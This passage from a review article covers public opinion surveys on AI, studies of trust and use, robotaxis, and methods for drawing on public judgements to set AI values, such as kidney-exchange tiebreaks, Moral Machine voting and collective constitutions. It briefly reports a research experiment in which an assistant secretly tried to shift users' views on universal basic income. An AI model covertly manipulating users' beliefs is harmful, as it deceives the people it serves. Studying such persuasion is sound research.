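| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
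| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021, there were about two mainly concerned people for every mainly excited one. By 2026 there were almost six.

Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", while later versions just said "artificial intelligence (AI)". This change explains little of the 14-point jump in the share who were mainly concerned. Pew was already using the new wording in December 2022, when that share was almost the same as a year earlier, and the jump came in the next eight months.

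The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Even in November 2024, only half of American adults had used a major AI tool, according to the Rutgers survey. So many of the people who became concerned in early 2023 were probably reacting to what they had heard about AI rather than to using it.

Ipsos found a similar rise worldwide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) reports that 52% of people in the Ipsos survey of May and June 2023 were nervous about AI products and services, 13 points more than in the previous round in December 2021. The list of countries changed between rounds, but the average rise was still 12 points in the 24 countries that took part in both, according to Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI*. The surveys can't show how much of the rise came before ChatGPT, because it was released between the two rounds. The share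 who were nervous was still 52% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026).

Gillespie and colleagues in Melbourne surveyed people in 17 countries just before ChatGPT's release and again in late 2024. Between the two surveys, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who considered them trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%, with increases in 15 of the 17 countries. In Japan, willingness to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%. South Korea was the only country where excitement grew, from 57% to 75%.

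Gillespie and colleagues think people have learned AI's limits by using it and now rely on it more carefully. But people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI averaged 2.6 out of 5 in both years. The explanation could still be right, since people who learn more about AI may also realise how much they don't know. A better test would be whether trust fell most among people whose use had grown most.

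Although Pew's main figure has hardly moved since 2023, some worries have grown. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a faster rise on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026) reports that in October 2026 more Americans than before worried that AI was moving too fast, and far more expected it to be bad for the environment and for schools. Pew's main question can't pick up such changes among people who were already mainly concerned, because it offers them no stronger answer.

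### Moral language in the news

News coverage changed at about the same time as opinion. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, analyses 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 for moral language, meaning the language of right and wrong. Headlines about AI used it roughly as often as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies with a long history of moral opposition. Moral language in AI headlines surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

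This order of events fits the idea that news coverage made people more concerned, because Pew's figures had not yet changed in mid-December 2022. But editors also choose headlines that match what readers already worry about. And headlines show how journalists write about AI, which may differ from how most people think about it.

The results of such studies also depend on how researchers sort words. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which reports a cautious bias in North American news about AI, labels the moral of each story with keywords and groups these under "caution" or "innovation". It counts "trust" as caution, so a story about patients who have come to trust a diagnostic program could be grouped with one about patients who refuse to.

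The preprint on moralisation also surveyed representative samples of Americans. Few opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said they wouldn't change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. People who objected morally to one use of AI also tended to object to others, from art to legal tools. If opponents are right about themselves, a good experience with one program will do little to win them over. But they may be misjudging how open they are to influence. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, most participants said that ChatGPT's advice hadn't affected their judgement, and many of them were mistaken.

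### What the wording changes

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from that year, each with a different question. The table shows three of them, with some figures from Gallup.

| Survey | Choice | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% | 85% |
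| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% | 81% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | Not offered | 34% | 62% |

Few Americans in Gallup's poll expected AI to do more good than harm, but a third did in Quinnipiac's. The main reason for the difference may be that Gallup offered a middle option and Quinnipiac did not. Gallup's middle group made up 52% of respondents. If the same people had answered both polls, 16 of those 52 percentage points would have moved to "more harm", 25 to "more good" and 11 to no opinion. People who choose the middle answer may therefore lean slightly in AI's favour.

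The two questions also differed in another way, which that calculation doesn't account for. Quinnipiac asked about people's "day-to-day lives", and someone may find AI useful at work but think it bad for the country. A pollster could separate the two explanations by offering the middle option to a random half of a sample but not the other half.

We can learn less about sampling from Roser's comparison, because he included only probability samples. Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers, while the other four polls used online panels recruited at random. He left out opt-in polls because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll suggested that a fifth of American adults under 30 consider the Holocaust a myth, but the figure was only 3% when Pew put the question to its own panel. Opt-in polls about AI aren't necessarily that inaccurate, but the differences described earlier between Prolific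 and the main AIMS sample show that the choice of panel can affect answers about AI too.

In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive. Strong enthusiasm is rare. In an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Pew found concern in both parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans mainly concerned.

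The trend since 2023 is less certain than the current balance of opinion. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup's 2025 result suggested that Americans were warming to AI, but Pew's figures showed almost no change. The overall share also hides a large rise among adults under 30, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports that young adults' concern has kept rising.

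### Do people like AI because they use it?

People who use AI more tend to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.48 in the Melbourne survey. Gillespie and colleagues also found that people with more AI training and a better understanding of AI used it more and accepted it more readily. A company might conclude that sceptics will change their minds once they try its product.

But the correlation could arise even if using AI had no effect on anyone. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people approve of AI and half don't, and that nobody changes their mind. In the first year, 80% of those who approve use AI, compared with 30% of the others. In the second year, many employers start to require it, and the figures rise to 90% and 60%.

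| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve of AI | 400 of 550 (73%) | 450 of 750 (60%) |
| Non-users who approve of AI | 100 of 450 (22%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |

In the first year, users are more than three times as likely as non-users to approve, although using AI hasn't persuaded any of them. In the second year, approval is lower in both groups. Among users, it is lower because more sceptics have started using AI, though a pollster might think that experience had put users off.

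There is evidence that attitudes affect use. In the last study in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, people who had taken the earlier surveys did a grading task in which they could use AI. Those with a moralisation score one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less, even when it would have benefited them. They had taken the surveys before the task, some more than a year before, so their behaviour in it can't have caused the attitudes they reported. Something else, such as their politics, might have influenced both their attitudes and their use of AI.

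Studies that follow the same people avoid the problem in the table because the group's membership doesn't change. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people three times over more than a year. They reported becoming more dependent on AI, but their average score for positive attitudes towards it fell from 3.84 to 3.65, and their score for negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. Both scores had risen slightly between the first and second surveys, so a shorter study would have suggested that both kinds of attitude were strengthening.

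Perhaps AI was becoming ordinary to them, like electricity. Pew's question could easily miss this, because someone whose excitement and concern fade together may give the same answer as before. But the study had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, and its 114 participants can't represent the whole country, where concern has grown.

Experience may also affect some judgements more than others. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed participants in three waves and found that ratings of AI's reliability rose over time, while ratings of how safely it handles data fell from 5.5 to 4.9 between the second and third waves. Users can often check whether an answer is right but can't see what happens to their data, so news reports or warnings at work may explain the fall better than using AI does.

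In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants talked to a chatbot over several sessions. Whichever version they used, over time they found it more competent and useful, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves, so personalisation can't be the whole cause. To test whether the conversations caused these changes, researchers would need another group that answered the same questions on the same days without talking to a chatbot.

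Random assignment would give the strongest evidence. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that talking to an AI shifted people's later preferences even if they hadn't chosen to. In the first three studies, people stated their preference right after a single short conversation, so the effect might have worn off by the next day. In a fourth study, run with OpenAI, the researchers therefore randomly assigned people to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with an AI every day for a month. Comparing these groups can show whether the subject of the conversations matters, but not the effect of using AI at all, because everyone used it.

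### Self-driving cars before and after robotaxis

Self-driving cars look like a good test of whether people's judgements of imagined AI stay the same once the AI is in use. Psychologists published many of their studies of these cars before robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, became a common sight in some cities. Those studies suggested that people would demand extremely safe cars, avoid buying one that might sacrifice them, and blame a car more than a human driver for the same crash.

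The demand for safety comes partly from drivers' overconfidence. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a representative survey of American drivers in which the median driver put herself in the best 25% and thought that two-thirds of crashes wouldn't happen if everyone drove as she did. These drivers therefore wanted self-driving cars to be far safer than human drivers actually are.

Even if robotaxis attract many passengers, this survey could still be right about people deciding whether to buy a self-driving car. A robotaxi usually replaces a taxi, a bus or a friend's car, so its passengers have less reason to compare it with their own driving. Many may also care more about the price and the waiting time than about crash rates they have never seen.

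Robotaxis are an even weaker test of the dilemma studies. Participants in the 2015 experiments knew whom the car would kill and said whether they would buy it. Robotaxi passengers don't own the car or choose its priorities, and few can know what it would do if it had to hit someone. Those who ride may not mind being sacrificed to save ten pedestrians, or they may never have thought about it. The Moral Machine's users also judged crashes, but what passengers and pedestrians see robotaxis do is almost always ordinary driving.

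Comparing robotaxi riders with non-riders has the same problem as comparing users of AI with non-users. People who are afraid of robotaxis don't get in, so riders would trust them more even if riding had no effect. Non-riders are also a mixed group. Some object to the cars, but others can't afford the fare, live outside the service area or prefer to cycle.

Residents who never ride are also important because they share the road with robotaxis whether they want to or not, and bear some of the risk without getting the convenience. In the dilemma studies, people judged differently as passengers and as bystanders. If researchers asked only riders, they would hear mostly from the people with the most to gain.

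Reactions to crashes are hard to compare too. A driverless car crash resembles the vignettes in which people blamed the machine most, because no human driver shares the blame. But the vignettes stated what the car had done wrong, while people may dispute the cause of a real crash for months. Residents may also have seen the cars drive past safely hundreds of times, which could make them more forgiving or make a death seem more shocking.

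People also judge imagined machines differently from existing ones in other areas. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* reports that people credited future AIs with more capacity for emotion than current ones. If a survey about AI's feelings doesn't specify which AI is meant, its results may therefore combine opinions of today's chatbots with opinions of machines that don't exist.

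### When the chatbot is gone before the results are out

Researchers who study chatbots can study a system that exists, but a newer one has often replaced it by the time the results appear. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), for example, reports an experiment on 4,927 people that ended on 2 April 2024, about a year before the paper appeared. In their 2024 paper on the Moral Turing Test, Aharoni and colleagues listed Bard among the chatbots that had drawn new attention to machine morality, but Google had already dropped that name when the paper came out.

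How much this matters depends on what a study measured. Aharoni and colleagues compared GPT-4's moral explanations with students', and a newer model might do better or worse. The search experiment depends less on the model. One group read AI-generated answers labelled as such. Another read AI-generated answers in the style of Google's search results and was told, falsely, that AI had not written them. Because AI wrote the answers for both groups, a difference between the groups can't come from AI writing better or worse answers than people do. Any difference does depend on what people thought of AI in the spring of 2024, though, and that may have changed since.

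The experiment also tested features such as references, explanations and highlighting of uncertain passages. The results for these features may hold for longer, since readers can check a reference whichever model wrote the answer. Krügel and colleagues' finding that people follow a chatbot's moral advice may also hold, because it is mostly about people. If newer models argue more persuasively than the ChatGPT of December 2022, the effect could now be larger.

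New models also complicate studies that follow the same people over time. Participants in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* rated AI as more reliable in later waves, perhaps because they had learned to use it better or because AI had improved. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding some people who have just started to use AI at each wave. If these newcomers rate AI as highly as people who have used it for a year, AI itself has probably improved. If the experienced users rate it higher, their experience may be the reason, though some people who disliked AI will have stopped using it by then.

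Rerunning an experiment with each major model would help as well. Researchers can make this easier by publishing their questions and materials, and by keeping part of the experiment unchanged. If each rerun includes the same old chatbot answers alongside the new ones, any change in how people rate the old answers must come from the people or the setting.

### Measuring a launch as it happens

To find out whether the launch of an AI system changes opinion, researchers need to survey people before the launch as well as after it. Suppose that 40% of a city's residents trust self-driving cars before robotaxis arrive, and 52% do a year later. In a similar city without robotaxis, trust rises from 40% to 47% over the same year. National news or better technology may account for the 7-point rise that both cities share, which leaves 5 points as the estimated effect of the launch.

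This estimate is right only if trust would have risen equally in both cities without the launch. Companies may choose cities where people already like new technology, and trust might have grown faster there anyway. Cities where the company plans to launch a year or two later would be a better comparison. Surveying the same residents both times would also show whether people changed their minds or enthusiasts moved in.

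A waiting list could help researchers measure the effect of riding. If a company admits people from the list at random, researchers can compare trust among those who got access with trust among those still waiting. Both groups wanted to ride, so any difference beyond chance should come from having access. But the result would apply only to people keen enough to join the list, not to people who have decided never to ride.

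For chatbots, researchers can provide the system themselves. In the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people used an assistant called OurAI, which secretly tried to change some users' views on universal basic income. Before the persuasion began, participants rated their trust in OurAI and in AI in general each week. People can come to rely on one assistant without thinking any better of the industry, and national polls that ask only about "AI" would not detect this. The experiment randomly assigned who faced the hidden persuasion, so it can show whether that persuasion damaged trust, but not what would have happened if people had never used the assistant.

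Frequent polls can show when trust changed, while a yearly survey can show only that it changed at some point since the previous one. The polling company Morning Consult asks about AI brands every day in more than 40 countries, and Laughlin uses the answers to plot monthly or quarterly trends in trust. The poll asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing", so it measures moral trust in a company more than confidence in its products. Someone could answer "not at all" and still think the company's chatbot gives good answers.

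## How can public judgements inform the values of AI systems?

Developers who want to use public judgements for value alignment must first decide whom to ask, how to combine conflicting answers, and how much authority to give the result.

### Whom to ask

Ethicists have thought more about moral dilemmas than most people, but they often disagree. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) cite evidence that how a question is framed affects philosophers' judgements too. They warn that relying on philosophers alone could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Developers know best what a system can do, but they need to please customers. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, the self-driving car industry is reluctant to say whether a car should save its passengers or other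 road users, because any answer could put off either buyers or the general public.

AI experts also expect much more good from AI than the public does. The table shows results from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with a figure on medical care that Stanford HAI reports from the same research. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

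| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will be good for medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |
| I am highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
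| I worry more about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |

The large gaps are in what people expect AI to do, not in what they think it should value. Two people who both want hospitals to save as many patients as possible may disagree about whether AI will help. The groups nearly agree on the last three rows, which come closer to values. But none of these questions required people to choose between values, such as privacy and safety, so we can't tell whether experts would give an AI different priorities.

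People's answers to questions about values can depend on what they expect AI to be able to do. Someone who says that an AI should never prescribe medicine may object on principle, or may expect it to get the dose wrong. Stanford HAI describes a project in which the public's forecasts of AI capabilities matched the experts' in only 9% of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

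The experts also disagreed among themselves. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts thought AI would be good for the country. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. A panel's advice may therefore depend on where its members work.

Developers also have reason to ask the people a system affects, such as pedestrians in the case of self-driving cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared organisations that could receive a donation, and many answered up to 100 questions. Models of their preferences predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.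 These people knew the work far better than strangers on a survey website would, but they also had interests of their own, since a food pantry gains from a rule that favours pantries like itself.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues built and tested a method for letting public judgements influence kidney exchanges, which are swaps between poorly matched pairs of patients and donors.

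The researchers first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four facts about patients that a policy for allocating kidneys should use and four that it should not. Eighty answers listed age as a fact to use and ten as one to leave out, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health habits, such as drinking, came next, followed by general health.

Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before the diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. From the choices, the researchers estimated a score *p* for each kind of patient, so that the chance of a participant choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is

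*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The formula therefore predicts that people would choose the healthier patient 1 / (1 + 0.236) = 81% of the time.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It uses the scores only to choose between arrangements that reach this number, because participants never said whether, for example, two young patients should come before three old ones. Suppose Ann has blood type A and a donor with type B, while Bob and Carl both have type B and donors with type A. Ann can swap with either man, so two patients will get kidneys either way. The original algorithm picks one of the men arbitrarily, whereas the adapted one picks Bob if he is 30, Carl is 70 and they are otherwise alike.

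In simulations of five years of matching, the tiebreak made a large difference to which patients got a match. Both algorithms matched about 62% of patients, but with the adapted one, healthy young patients who rarely drank got a match nearly twice as often as old, heavy-drinking patients with a history of cancer. The change mostly affected pairs who were hard to match, such as those in which the patient had blood type O.

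Noothigattu and colleagues object that the scores don't measure how much society gains by saving each patient. Scores of 1 and 0.236 show how reliably people prefer the first patient to the second, not that her life is worth four times as much. This problem had little effect here, because Freedman and colleagues got almost the same matches with nearly equal scores in the same order. It could matter a great deal if an algorithm used the scores to choose between saving one patient and saving two.

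Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They want doctors, patients and donors to take part, and medical experts to explain, for example, the outlook for someone whose cancer is in remission. But they doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way for a self-driving car to settle a dilemma by something like a vote. They used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, or about 14 choices each. An algorithm estimated from each person's choices how much weight they gave to 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of girls or whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers then averaged the weights across all the visitors. The car would use these averages only if it had no technical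 way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle the matter. It would then add up the weights for each possible outcome and choose the outcome with the highest total.

Averaging voters' weights is fast, but it can overrule a majority. Suppose three voters all give a weight of 1 to saving an adult, but give weights of 1, 1.5 and 6.5 to saving a child. Two of them would rather save two adults than one child, but the average weight for a child is 3, so the car saves the child.

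Such conflicts seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged weights gave the same result as a simulated vote 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. But the simulated vote used models of the voters, which may be wrong. In a separate test with invented voters, models that learned from 30 choices per voter picked the right winner about 84% of the time, and Moral Machine users made fewer than half that many choices. The test also can't show whether the winning choice is morally right.

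### When majorities form a cycle

Sometimes there is no majority view to find. Suppose that three equally large groups rank three rules for deciding who gets the next kidney.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Youngest patient | Longest wait | Best medical match |
| Patients | Longest wait | Best medical match | Youngest patient |
| Doctors | Best medical match | Youngest patient | Longest wait |

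Suppose parents, patients and doctors disagree about which patient should get priority. Parents and doctors prefer the youngest patient to the one who has waited longest. Parents and patients prefer the one who has waited longest to the best medical match. Patients and doctors prefer the best match to the youngest. Each rule loses to another by two groups to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If officials first put the youngest against the longest-waiting, and then the winner against the best match, the best match wins. If they start with the longest-waiting against the best match, the youngest wins.

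Giving points for each place doesn't help here, because all three rules would tie. It can also make the choice between two options depend on which other options are available. Suppose half the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, X beats Y by six points to five for every two voters. If U and V drop out, first place is worth two points and Y beats X by three to two, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. A car that decided this way might choose differently between braking and swerving because of a third manoeuvre that it would not make in either case.

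Noothigattu and colleagues' method avoids both problems because it gives each outcome a single score, whatever the alternatives are. But this means it can't represent a cycle. If the public's preferences form one, the car will still produce a clear answer, and that answer won't reveal the conflict.

### Asking the public about chatbots

In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, the company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and compared the result with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The two models did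 about equally well on tests of knowledge and maths, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public judgements with the company's existing rules, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English, each ranked four chatbot answers per request for 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. They didn't read the Spec. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

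The 80% figure depends on how GPT-5 interpreted the Spec, which leaves a lot open. OpenAI also notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, which may have made the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected others as wrong in principle or impractical. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, so it may have misunderstood what they wanted. The adopted changes affect users only if OpenAI's models follow the Spec. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

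*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same participants to study why people prefer one answer to another. For each request, participants rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The criteria often conflicted. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion was that the answer should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context.

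Hitzig and colleagues published the full set of about 15,000 criteria and a shorter version with up to four popular and compatible criteria per request. They acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. The full version can give one person a lot of influence. It weights each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and a criterion added by a participant was rated only by the participant who added it. If that person rated it 10, it has a weight of 10, which is more than the weight of 4 × 2 = 8 for a criterion that 16 people rated 4 on average.

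The researchers then had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking more often, for about 75% of pairs. A chatbot that follows such criteria may therefore suit the group but still disappoint many of its members. Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal to compare several models in the GPT-5 family, but not to change a model.

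Two other projects collected data that developers can use to train or test models. For PRISM (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. Community Alignment (2025) contains almost 200,000 comparisons of model answers by people in five countries. It also found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. When people choose between several typical chatbot answers, the one they want may therefore be missing, much as the Moral Machine did not offer equal treatment as an option.

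### Is the popular answer the right one?

Even if 80% of people would save a child before an old man, it doesn't follow that a car should. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects on these grounds to judging a machine's ethics by how closely its decisions match survey answers. That method uses survey data in place of moral facts, so a car could get a perfect score while copying the majority's mistakes.

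The majority has made serious moral mistakes before. Savulescu and colleagues point out that most people once accepted the subordination of women, and that in some smaller studies of dilemmas people favoured their compatriots or discriminated by race. The Moral Machine didn't ask about race, which kept racial preferences out of the data. But *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving out race is itself an ethical choice. The designers had to make that choice before they had any answers to learn from. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a trait doesn't guarantee fairness, because less obvious biases can remain. For instance, a rule that penalises drinking will disadvantage any group in which drinking is more common.

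Answers can also change with people's mood or the wording of the question. The philosopher John Harris has called the Moral Machine experiment "useless" for deciding whom a car should spare.

Savulescu and colleagues reply that ignoring the public doesn't solve these problems. No moral theory is generally accepted, and policymakers could pick the one that suits their prejudices. Most theories also rest partly on intuitions about particular cases, so excluding the public's intuitions means relying on those of a few philosophers. They argue that an intuition people share across many cultures deserves some weight, unless it turns out to come from bias.

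Their other main reply is that public support helps make a policy legitimate in a democracy, which is a reason in its favour, though not a decisive one. Public support also matters for the practical reason mentioned earlier, that safer cars save no lives if people refuse to buy them. Neither argument assumes that the majority is right, so both give a government reason to take public opinion into account even when it thinks the public is mistaken, perhaps by explaining a rule better or introducing it more slowly.

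The argument from legitimacy is weaker for a company. Citizens can vote out a government that ignores them, but OpenAI's participants had no such power over the company, which chose the questions and decided which proposals to accept. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy.

### Weighing the public against the experts

Savulescu and colleagues base their own proposal on reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit together. They want policymakers to do something similar with the public's judgements.

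Researchers would first screen the survey data by checking that the sample represents the population, that irrelevant changes in wording don't change the answers, and that people had time to think. Where possible, they would also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Behaviour also needs careful interpretation, since women who would continue the pregnancy may be less likely to take the test.

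Groups of citizens would then discuss the issue, and policymakers would compare the public's judgements with the main moral theories. The more theories support a judgement, the stronger the case for letting it influence policy. Savulescu and colleagues apply this method to self-driving cars, using utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism. Kantian ethics forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Contractualism, in their simplified version, favours the rule people would choose behind a veil of ignorance.

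| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Not on a strict reading | Yes | Yes |
| Save the young | No | Yes | Probably, if the age gap is large |
| Save women | No | No | No |
| Save people without a disability | No | Depends on how the disability affects well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe |

They conclude that self-driving cars should ignore sex when choosing whom to save, no matter how many people want to save women first, but that there is a strong case for letting the public's preference for saving more people influence policy. On a strict Kantian view, a rescuer should toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five, but only two of 109 people in an earlier study chose to do so. Whether cars should consider age or disability needs more discussion and evidence.

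Bonnefon and colleagues draw on this proposal to suggest what to do in different cases, depending on whether experts and the public agree.

| Experts | Public | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Shares their view | Follow it |
| Agree | Divided | Probably follow the experts, and explain why |
| Agree | Agrees on the opposite | Investigate whether the public's view comes from bias |
| Reasonably divided | Agrees | Perhaps follow the public, if its view is robust and free of prejudice |
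| Reasonably divided | Divided | No recommendation |

It is hard to decide which row applies. Experts are divided on age, since the German commission disagrees with utilitarians. The Moral Machine results suggest that the public agrees on saving the young, but Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option, and their results suggest otherwise. Savulescu and colleagues considered the Moral Machine data fairly robust, partly because people who saw only pictures answered like those who also read descriptions. That comparison couldn't detect the effect of leaving out the equal treatment option, so their screening was probably too lenient.

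Screening also gives power to the people who do it. If they can discard a popular view as prejudice before the discussion starts, the public may reasonably suspect that its answers count only when experts agree with them. Publishing the discarded answers and the reasons for discarding them would help.

Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums, which governments could hold instead, often give crude results that don't capture people's reasons. According to a job notice that Bauer (2026) posted, Singapore now has a national research programme named after collective reflective equilibrium, which covers AI as well as medicine.

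When both experts and the public are divided, developers could let each user choose. OpenAI suggests that future models might have several sets of default behaviour for people with different views. This could work for how a chatbot discusses religion, since one user's choice has little effect on anyone else. Savulescu and colleagues reject user choice for self-driving cars because it would lead to the social dilemma described earlier, in which owners protect their own families at other people's expense.
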